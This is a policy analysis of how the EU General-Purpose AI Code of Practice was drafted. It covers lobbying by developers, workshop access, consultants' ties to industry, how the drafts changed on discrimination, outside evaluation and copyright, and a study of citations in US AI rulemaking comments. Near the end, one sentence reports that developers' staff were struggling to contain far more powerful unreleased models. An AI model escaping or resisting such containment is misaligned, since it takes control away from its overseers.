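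Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models. By then, providers were about to attend their fourth workshop. Van der Geest said participants at the civil society workshop were told that only minor changes were still possible. Such late access lets a group correct wording, but it is of little use to a group that thinks the code lists the wrong risks.

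The Commission rejects the charge of unequal treatment. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had engaged "through the same channels". Everyone could send written comments on the same terms, but the Commission's own announcements describe workshops for providers only, so his statement about the channels was wrong.

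Companies could also reach the drafters outside the formal process. Google met the Commission privately in January 2025. Microsoft and Google sent confidential papers to national governments, whose representatives had their own meetings with the chairs. The US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Charities can also lobby governments, and the chairs could meet anyone who asked, but a civil society source told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. There is no public record of how many private meetings the chairs held, or with whom.

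The most serious allegation concerns the last months, when no new draft was public. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article published on 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a small number of leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired that year, and Oueslati worked on the AI Act at a think tank, so both were well placed to hear of such an arrangement. They did not name the companies or explain how they knew. If they are right, those companies could object to wording that other participants had no chance to defend.

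### How far to trust the April 2025 investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl drew on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers that companies had not meant to publish. These included papers from Microsoft and Google, one from Meta on the second draft, and a BusinessEurope document sent to a Swedish ministry. The two groups also saw a private complaint about the procedure that the European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' associations, had made to the responsible commissioner.

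Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and their report's framing reflects this. They mainly quote participants from civil society and authors' organisations, several of them anonymous. No chair or company employee gives a first-hand account of the workshops. The Commission and the AI Office had not replied by the time of publication. The investigators do not say how many people they interviewed or how they chose them. Some of the named sources also had their own interests. The European Writers' Council confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that two of its officers had spoken to the investigators, and its members were in a dispute with AI companies over the use of their books.

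These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The Commission announced both the provider workshops and the late workshop for civil society, so those findings don't depend on anonymous sources. Van der Geest described the restrictions in the meetings under her own name, and hundreds of attendees could have contradicted her. The claim that officials sometimes sidestepped controversial questions is weaker because it comes from unnamed participants, who may have been disappointed with the answers.

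The report's larger conclusion, that privileged access weakened the code, needs evidence from changes in the text as well as from the meeting rules. The investigators also published more than two months before the code was final, so they could not compare the final text with what the companies had asked for.

### Were developers outnumbered?

Google, by contrast, complained at its January meeting with the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Disruptive Competition Project also argued that the process gave developers too small a voice, saying that they know the technology best and would have to apply the code.

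Developers were a small minority. But participants did not vote on the text, and the chairs could adopt a measure that most participants opposed, so having more participants gave no group control over the outcome. Numbers mattered most in the ranking of questions for the plenaries, where 30 companies could not outvote hundreds of charities, publishers and academics. Google's complaint was fair in that setting, but the workshops more than made up for the developers' disadvantage there.

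A better argument for the workshops is that only providers could tell the drafters what was feasible. An outside expert may know that a test would be informative without knowing how long it takes on an unreleased model, or whether the engineers who would run it are also needed to fix the problems it finds. Companies may also be unwilling to discuss security measures in front of a thousand people. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could count as a compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and in return had given providers direct access.

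Others can judge some feasibility claims as well as developers can. The Disruptive Competition Project argued against mandatory outside assessment partly on the grounds that very few third parties could do the work in time. Independent evaluators know their own capacity better than developers do, yet the Commission's plans of March 2025 did not include a workshop for them. The AI Office could also have asked providers for written feasibility claims and published them without the trade secrets, so that others could reply.

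Nemitz and Oueslati give a reason for caution when companies claim that a rule is infeasible. They recall that Google first said it could not handle requests to remove search results under EU privacy law, and that it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They also say carmakers have often called emission limits impossible and then met them. Nemitz and Oueslati chose these examples, and their list would not include a company that had correctly called a rule impossible. Still, the examples show that a firm can sincerely or tactically call something infeasible when it is only expensive.

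The providers' interests also differed. In the third draft, 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to models with systemic risk, which only a few companies make. A smaller European provider had little to lose from strict duties on its largest American competitors and might have told the chairs so. The Commission has not published enough to show whether any did.

### The consultants who handled the comments

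*EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, July 2024) reported that external consultants would manage the drafting. The contract went to the consulting firms Wavestone (France) and Intellera (Italy) and to the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In its call, the AI Office had described such work as logistical and administrative, but its examples included "consolidating inputs". People who dealt with the consultants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters and collected questions for meetings.

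Whoever summarises the submissions can be influential when a few unpaid experts have three weeks to deal with hundreds of them. If the summary omits an argument, the person writing the clause may never see it. This can happen even if the summariser favours no one, but a conflict of interest would make it more worrying.

All three contractors had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when the firm was already working on the code. Wavestone was also a partner of Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. Accenture, which had bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members paid between €15,000 and €30,000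 a year and could give input on its research priorities.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in choosing contractors. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. Much depends on what the consultants did, which Wavestone refused to disclose, citing its customers' privacy. Nobody has identified a summary that misrepresented a submission. The ties created a risk of bias, which the Commission could have reduced by publishing the summaries next to the original comments.

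On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they objected in particular to Wavestone and Intellera, as firms with a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. Their complaint relied on the Commission's tender conditions, which barred contractors whose conflicting interests might harm their work. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

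The Ombudsman appears not to have published a decision on the complaint as of December 2026. In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (May 2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho described three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of which concerned the consultants. One was about a possible gap between the code and the AI Act on reporting energy consumption. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* traces that case to a complaint from a member of the European Parliament.

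An earlier case suggests that a complaint can lead the Commission to end a consultancy's contract. In 2023 the European Ombudsman looked into the Commission's contract with a consultancy specialising in competition law for a study of EU merger policy. The Commission ended the contract during the inquiry because people might see the results as biased, and the Ombudsman closed the case. Ending a contract would have come too late for the code, because the complainants filed only five weeks before the final text appeared.

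### Which records are public

The call, the three drafts and the final code are public, and the European Commission has named the chairs, but the discussions that led from one draft to the next are much harder to follow. The Commission promised high-level minutes of the provider workshops to all plenary participants, though not to the public (*First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said in April 2025 that participants had not received them. Nicole Pfister Fetz, general secretary of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

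In December 2025, a researcher asked the Commission for the drafting documents, which included about five sets of workshop minutes, the 427 consultation submissions and nearly 1,000 feedback forms. The Commission first proposed that the researcher narrow the request to 15 documents. Its later replies had 17 attachments in total, which is probably a small part of the file unless some of them are large bundles. Participants can publish their own submissions, but those would not include anything a company preferred to keep private.

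Full release of the minutes would be of limited help. The workshops took place under Chatham House rules, which allow people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The minutes could therefore show that providers objected to a duty without showing which company objected, or whether it presented a test result or warned that it would not sign. The chairs heard the arguments, but they signed a confidentiality declaration and cannot disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

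## What changed between the EU drafts, and why?

The drafts show what the chairs changed and sometimes why, though the minutes of the provider workshops are not public. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, are named on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second draft is the most useful for tracing influence because, unlike the final text, it has boxes explaining many of its changes, some of which identify which side had asked for what.

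| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including "large-scale discrimination" | Five, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Four, with discrimination left for "potential consideration" | Four, without discrimination |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | "Qualified external assessors", for some risks only | Harder for a company to exempt itself | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions |
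| Copyright checks on datasets from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, assurances and random samples | Efforts to obtain "adequate information" | No measure |
| Indicators and reports | Indicators planned, yearly self-assessment | Indicators with targets, self-assessment every six months | No indicators, "sharpened" reporting | No indicators, a report to the AI Office before release |

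The chairs called the first draft "light in detail" and warned in the second that new wording might not last. They had therefore not always settled on the duties that disappeared between drafts.

### How discrimination became optional

The first draft required signatories to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The second draft kept this risk but defined it more precisely. The definition covered harm from a model's own tendencies, for example when many organisations use the model to make important decisions about people, and excluded deliberate misuse and lawful speech.

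The first draft had a list of compulsory risks and said that signatories "may" identify others. The second draft called the others "additional risks for consideration" and made signatories "commit to considering" them, which was slightly stricter. Corporate Europe Observatory is therefore only partly right when it reports that the second draft introduced a weaker category, which gave lobbyists somewhere to move an unwanted risk.

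In their confidential papers to national governments, Google and Microsoft then asked for the risk of discrimination to become optional in the code. They used identical wording, which Corporate Europe Observatory takes as proof that they had coordinated. That is probably right, even if both companies copied the sentence from a trade association. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, governments learned almost nothing from the second paper that they had not learned from the first. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no technical reason for the request. The companies complained more generally that the code went beyond the scope of the AI Act and would hold back innovation.

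In the third draft, as the companies wanted, a developer now had to examine the risk of discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

Both conditions come from the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the change has a respectable legal explanation. Small models and old scoring systems discriminate too, and the chairs may have concluded that discrimination was not specific to the most capable models. The AI Office had also raised a legal doubt before the companies sent their papers. In a box in the second draft, it said that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign, and that the list might belong in its own guidelines.

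The legal argument made the change defensible but not necessary. The definition also names fundamental rights, and it had not changed since the chairs twice put discrimination on the list. A strict reading would also cast doubt on manipulation, because much weaker models can write propaganda, yet manipulation stayed on the list.

The change lasted into the final safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out in July in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow "a structured process" for finding other systemic risks (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, a vice-chair's unofficial copy of the text). That process covers risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination can still be included. But a developer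 must analyse the four listed risks whatever it thinks of them, whereas it can decide at the start that discrimination is not systemic and go no further.

One defence of this outcome is that discrimination depends on how a customer uses a model, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. But according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), those rules will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. That leaves a longer gap than the chairs had reason to expect in March 2025.

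The record doesn't prove that the two papers caused the change. The second draft received 336 survey responses, according to the third draft, and other respondents may have made the same request. Still, the change concerned scope, the known requests came from companies that would save work, and nobody has produced a test result to support it. By the signs set out earlier, bargaining power or a legal judgement explains the change better than technical knowledge does.

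### Changes that drew on specialist knowledge

The first draft also listed the automated use of models for AI research as a systemic risk. In the second draft, the chairs moved it from the systemic risks to a list of capabilities to take into account, and mentioned it again under loss of human oversight. They explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". This corrected a category error, because a model that can do AI research may or may not cause harm, and an evaluator has to measure the ability before asking what harm could follow.

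A second correction depended on knowing how companies work. The first draft required developers to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents said that legal departments would then want to approve any research on systemic risks before it began. The chairs found this persuasive, so they dropped the rule and instead asked developers for the reasoning behind each decision to release a model.

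The objection is plausible, and an outsider would probably not have thought of it. It is also very hard to check without working at a developer. The change lets a company write one document for itself and another for its regulator. This is a good example of influence through knowledge, but it's not clear the rule got better.

More detail could also make it easier to check whether a duty had been met. Respondents of every kind wanted to know who would count as a qualified outside assessor. In response, the second draft set requirements for expertise in the risk, experience testing models, information security and independence from the developer.

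### Outside evaluation survived

Developers objected strongly to compulsory outside evaluation. The second draft records arguments from developers that there were too few evaluators, that the requirement could become a system of prior approval, and that the work might be unnecessary and burdensome. Other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft.

The chairs compromised in the second draft. A developer needed outside assessors for a risk if it lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself, or if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the market. It could disagree with the assessors' conclusions as long as it said so in its report. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own staff and explain why.

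The third draft was stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that was critical of the draft as a whole, welcomed changes that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude" from outside assessment. The final text also requires outside assessment. According to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt only if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

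The second exemption is a sensible way to handle developers' claim that there are too few evaluators, which drafters can't check. It excuses developers only if they search for evaluators and fail to find them, so the claim no longer has to be settled during the negotiations. Developers also gain nothing from exaggerating the shortage unless the AI Office accepts half-hearted searches. The first exemption requires more trust in developers, because they supply much of the evidence that two models are similarly safe.

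The second draft also called for "secure and non-restrictive" access to models after release, and suggested that developers grant it within 30 days of a request. An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected that this went far beyond current practice, in which developers give selected assessors access under strict conditions. It proposed alternatives such as bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). The chairs later dropped all such indicators, including the 30-day target, but Samwald and colleagues kept a duty to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after release.

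### Copyright checks disappeared

Industry resisted most strongly on copyright. Someone at a non-profit who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the pushback on external evaluation was "nothing compared to" the pushback on copyright. The European employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

Developers train models partly on datasets that other organisations have collected. Under the first draft, developers would carry out due diligence before signing a contract for such data. The second draft specified that a developer would seek assurances from the supplier, judge whether they were plausible and, if they were not enough, examine random samples. The developer would not have to check every work.

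Google and Microsoft complained that this would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. The paper in the German lobby register contains the same complaint in almost the same words, and a request that the drafters delete both this measure and another on lawful access to protected works. It may be one of the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory saw, or a related one, though it does not mention discrimination.

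Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council said that companies had used writers' books without asking and that writers now had to prove it. They often can't, because only the developer knows what is in the training data.

According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft only required developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected third-party datasets had obeyed robots.txt, the file websites use to specify which automated visitors they accept. The final text has no measure on third-party datasets. Lawyers at William Fry noted the lack of safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. What remained of the duty was therefore dropped after March 2025, when no new draft was public and, if Nemitz and Oueslati are right, a few US companies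 could see the text.

Under the second draft, developers would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure that they had lawful access. The third draft barred developers from getting around technical protections such as paywalls, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025). An inspector can test the new rule much more easily, because a crawler either bypassed a paywall or did not. But the rule applies only to crawling the web. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, called this a "rather curious limitation" in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025). Another group, Open Future, warned that downloading a collection of pirated books could fall outside the rule.

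The rule on pirate websites changed in much the same way. Under the second draft, developers were to avoid "widely known" pirate sites, a vague category. The third draft covered sites that courts or public authorities had recognised as pirate services. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' group, objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that court cases take so long that developers could use most pirate sites in the meantime.

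The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says its copyright section keeps the core of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form". That is fair for the rules on paywalls but not for those on third-party datasets, which changed from checking whether a supplier had respected copyright to checking whether its crawlers had obeyed one kind of file.

None of this required much knowledge of AI. An engineer could have said how many samples are enough to judge a large dataset, but the industry's main objection was about the burden of proof, and a copyright lawyer with no connection to a developer can assess that objection.

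### Indicators gave way to reports

The chairs planned from the start to attach performance indicators to the duties, but ran out of time to include them in the first draft. The second draft had dozens. Many measured paperwork. One, for example, set a 100% target for the percentage of commitments for which a developer had written down a procedure. Another measured whether a company's assessments of its own framework "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded companies for not finding problems. A few were more useful, including the 30-day limit for giving evaluators access.

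The paper in the lobby register called for "streamlined and outcome oriented" indicators. It objected in particular to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment, reasonably arguing that this could discourage developers from automating the work. The third draft removed every indicator, which the paper had not requested, and offered what it called "sharpened" reporting commitments instead. techUK (2025), a British technology trade body, called this a major change.

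Later drafts of the code omit some poor measures and a few good ones. A regulator can learn more from reports than from percentages, but reports require skilled staff to read and are harder to compare between companies.

The paper also objected that self-assessments every six months would divert safety engineers to redundant documentation. The first draft had called for yearly ones. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues returned to yearly assessments, or earlier if a developer has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate. In most cases, they still require new reports every six months on a developer's most capable models. The industry got part of what it wanted, and the drafters could have checked its argument about staff time by asking how many hours an assessment takes.

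The public lost more access to developers' safety documents than the AI Office did. Under the first draft, developers would have published their frameworks and safety reports with sensitive parts removed. Under the final text, in Zacherl's copy, they publish summaries "as necessary".

### Why did the drafters give way?

Technical argument explains some of the changes, but not the ones that critics minded most.

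| Change | Ground given | Who could judge it | Likeliest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research moved from risks to capabilities | An ability is not a harm | Any AI researcher | Knowledge |
| Reports no longer identical to internal ones | Lawyers would obstruct research | Mainly people inside developers | Knowledge, hard to verify |
| Exemption when no evaluator is available | Too few evaluators exist | Evaluators themselves | Knowledge, with a built-in check |
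| Yearly instead of six-monthly assessments | Waste of safety staff's time | Anyone with figures on hours | Mixed |
| Discrimination made optional | Beyond the scope of the Act | Lawyers | Legal judgement or bargaining |
| Checks on third-party datasets removed | Reversed burden of proof | Copyright lawyers | Bargaining |

The AI Act limited what the code could require, since a code that explains how to comply with a law can't freely add duties. But those limits don't account for the pattern. The Act requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law in general, which doesn't explain why the code deals mainly with web crawling. The Act does help explain why outside evaluation survived, because the chairs could cite one of its recitals in support.

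Developers had leverage because they were free not to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said in February 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also expressed doubt about signing. An unnamed civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code without the big companies' signatures would be "a joke", so the drafters wanted to concede enough to get them. Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argue that some in the EU judged the code's success by whether companies signed it, which let companies weaken it by threatening to refuse.

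That threat gave developers leverage only to the extent that the Commission wanted their signatures. A developer that refuses to sign still has to obey the AI Act and must find another way to show that it does. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, calls the code the "default and straightforward" way to demonstrate compliance, so a developer that refuses gives up the simpler route. Nemitz and Oueslati add that the Commission could have adopted the code, or even a stricter version, without the companies' consent. The Commission seems to have been reluctant to do so.

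Politics helps explain this reluctance. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. That month the US government also threatened tariffs over taxes and fines on American technology companies. A week after Meta and Google had criticised the code, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for it, promised at the summit that it would create no "extra burden". The Commission was also dropping a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

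The third draft was due in the week of 17 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but came out on 11 March. The chairs were therefore probably still revising it during these events, which could have influenced it. The letter from the US mission to the EU, which also pressed for a pause in applying the AI Act, became public only at the end of April. It is unlikely to have influenced the third draft but could have influenced the final text.

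The political climate can explain why the third draft was softer overall, but not why its requirements for outside evaluation became stricter while assessing discrimination risks became optional. The particular arguments and the drafters' own priorities must have mattered too. Developers cared most about copyright, so the drafters may also have thought that concessions there would do the most to secure signatures.

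### Who signed

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that by 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI had committed to signing and Meta had refused. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's (2025) list of signatories, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

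The concessions did not win over Meta, which had announced its position five months before there was a final text. xAI accepted the chapter on the most dangerous models but rejected the one on copyright, even after the chairs had weakened it. Google and Microsoft had objected to the duty of outside evaluation but signed a code that kept it, so dropping it had not been a condition for signing.

Most of the verdicts from civil society groups were on the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged its safeguards "considerably diluted" since the first. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern" about the treatment of fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the process, while others stayed because they feared the code would become even weaker without them. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) was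 less severe, calling the draft "a mixed bag".

Lobbying did not remove a duty to publish technical documentation, because the first draft had only "encouraged" developers to consider publishing it. Some of the criticism therefore went too far. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US research group that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft made developers disclose only contact details to the public. The final text has the same rule for technical documentation.

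### The text in use

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Four months is too short to learn how strictly it will interpret a phrase like "similarly safe". The European Ombudsman's inquiry into energy reporting may show sooner whether the code left out something the Act requires.

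AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also tested the wording. Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the Act and the code apply to these agents. They find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity. They also warn that such codes leave developers much discretion over how to deal with these dangers, which could weaken the limits on agents.

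The change that now looks most important received little attention. The first draft required a safety report for every model with systemic risk that a company developed, while the second required one only for those it placed on the EU market. The accompanying box explains why the report had a new name and no longer had to match the internal version, but not why the requirement covered fewer models. The Act's focus on products placed on the market is a likely reason.

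The final text kept the narrower rule. Developers must still assess and reduce risks while building a model, but they don't have to send the AI Office the full report until they bring the model to market. In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI staff were struggling to contain far more powerful unreleased models. The final wording did not cover those models, though the first draft's would have.

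## Who supplies the evidence in public comments?

The EU workshops left no public record of which company said what. In the United States, anyone can submit written comments on a federal agency's proposed rules. Agencies usually post these comments in an online file called a docket, with the names of the organisations that sent them. Dockets are therefore a good place to check whether developers supply the technical evidence that officials lack.

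### What an agency must do with a comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency making a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) explains that courts can then review whether the agency arbitrarily disregarded the record. Agencies also have to respond to comments, a duty that Levin's *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* traces to court decisions. A detailed objection therefore has some force even if the agency dislikes it, because an agency that ignores it could lose in court.

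An agency usually issues a request for information before it proposes a rule, and often before it has decided whether to regulate at all. At that stage it has no proposed text to defend in court. The duty to consider and answer comments on a proposed rule does not apply, so the agency can use the answers it likes and ignore the rest. The White House used this procedure for its 2025 AI Action Plan and received 10,068 comments.

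### How Tran and colleagues counted citations

Tran and colleagues searched the US government's official journal of rules and notices for terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They also filed freedom of information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not published.

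The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, reasoning that such comments are rarely substantive. They also removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations, using separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. In a check against 101 hand-annotated documents, about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the format. Of the 26,540 sources the researchers classified, 54% were websites, 20% research articles, 19% government documents and 6% legal sources.

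Tran and colleagues sorted the commenters into six types and compared them using negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely. Their model estimates how many sources each type would cite in a comment of the same length. It also adjusts for organisations that commented many times and for dockets where comments tended to cite more sources. Businesses, the largest group with 709 comments, are the baseline.

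| Commenter type | All sources, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 3.4 |
| Government | 2.15 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | No clear difference |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.6 |

A business comment of typical length cites about four sources, and a university comment of that length would cite nearly ten. The estimates of total sources are too uncertain to rank universities, civil society, government and trade associations against one another. The estimate for universities' research citations is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6 to 14.6 times the business rate, but the gap is large even at the low end.

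Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms writing fairly informal comments and associations supplying the legal and official references. If so, the business figures alone understate how much documentation industry as a whole provides.

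### Preprints and self-citation

Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, accounted for 41.9% of citations to research articles. Tran and colleagues found no clear difference between commenter types in their use of preprints after allowing for comment length and the habits of particular organisations. Of the 921 different preprints that commenters cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The use of preprints may reflect AI research more than the commenters, since AI researchers routinely publish preprints and anyone can read them without a subscription.

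More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but the top 5% of commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations. These 38 commenters were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so heavy self-citation was concentrated in particular organisations more than in industry.

Of the research papers that businesses cited, 15.6% were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. These figures contradict the paper's discussion, which calls businesses the most frequent citers of their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64.1% of it was in preprint form, compared with 38.5% for universities. An official reading a company's account of its own research is therefore more likely to be relying on work that no outside reviewer had approved at the time. However, the business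 figure is based on only 117 works, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

### Does this rule out information capture?

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, because businesses did not supply more technical information or cite more formal literature than other commenters. This counts against one version of the worry, in which companies overwhelm regulators with research papers, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier developers.

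"Business" covers any commercial firm that commented on AI. Dinesh collected 36 comments that leading AI companies submitted to federal consultations for *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University. Even if all 36 were in the sample, they would be only about 5% of the business comments, so the other comments would largely determine the average. The paper's appendices give no separate results for any developer.

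Comparing comments at equal length also removes differences in volume, which are central to Wagner's theory about what companies submit. In this model, doubling a comment's length is associated with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite roughly as many sources as the university. The results do not show which type of commenter wrote the most. The researchers also left out the second and later attachments in 165 submissions, which were mostly duplicates or supporting material such as research papers. This makes sense for a study of citations, but it could also exclude the long technical annexes that Wagner worries about.

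Requests for information also create little of the pressure from lawsuits on which Wagner's theory depends, so a company has less reason to submit everything it has. Even if there were no information capture in these dockets, it could still occur with a binding rule on frontier models.

The most valuable things a developer knows may not appear in its citations. A developer that describes an internal test has nothing public to cite, while a university researcher making a similar point has to cite a paper. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own authority. A company that cites little could have no evidence, or it could have evidence that nobody else can see. In the second case, officials are in the position of the decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model, who can't check what the adviser says.

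Developers also publish many technical reports on their own websites. The study would usually count such a report as a website, in the same category as a news story, which could make developers' comments look less technical than they are. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the cited websites contain.

Evidence from developers can also reach an agency through other commenters. If a university cites a paper by OpenAI researchers, the study credits the citation to the university. The study looked up the cited authors' affiliations, but used them only to detect self-citation. Publishing the share of all cited research that came from developers would be easy and useful.

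Individuals wrote at least four-fifths of the short comments, so dropping those comments probably had little effect on the comparison between businesses and universities. But it removed three-quarters of the comments, so the results describe who supplies documented evidence and cover little of what most members of the public told the government.

Tran and colleagues borrow two roles from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, while an "honest broker" widens the range of options. The researchers see businesses as issue advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers, mainly because civil society organisations cite many kinds of sources. These labels are based on how much commenters cite and from where, but the study did not record which policies they supported. A campaign group can cite fifty varied sources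 that all favour the same policy, so the counts support a narrower conclusion, that civil society comments are better documented.

### Do comments change final rules?

Officials seem to value evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But officials may value a comment without changing a rule because of it, and research on other fields has found mixed results about which commenters get the changes they want.

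*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as business's share of the comments rose. Information alone does not easily explain that growth, since by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning the twentieth company with the same bias adds little to what the first said. Officials may have taken the number of companies as a sign of political strength, or nobody may have supplied opposing evidence on the rules where business dominated.

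Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters later found such a lack of opposition in a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, the companies subject to these rules wrote a large majority of the detailed comments and also dominated informal meetings with officials. The AI dockets seem more balanced, since universities and charities supply plenty of documented comments. That could change if an agency proposed binding duties, because frontier developers would then have more at stake and would hold most of the relevant test results.

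Love found that agencies often cite comments without changing the rule, and argues that they do this to build a record that will hold up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. *When Will They Listen?* reports that, for rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance significantly less often. A company could therefore win many small changes without weakening the rule.

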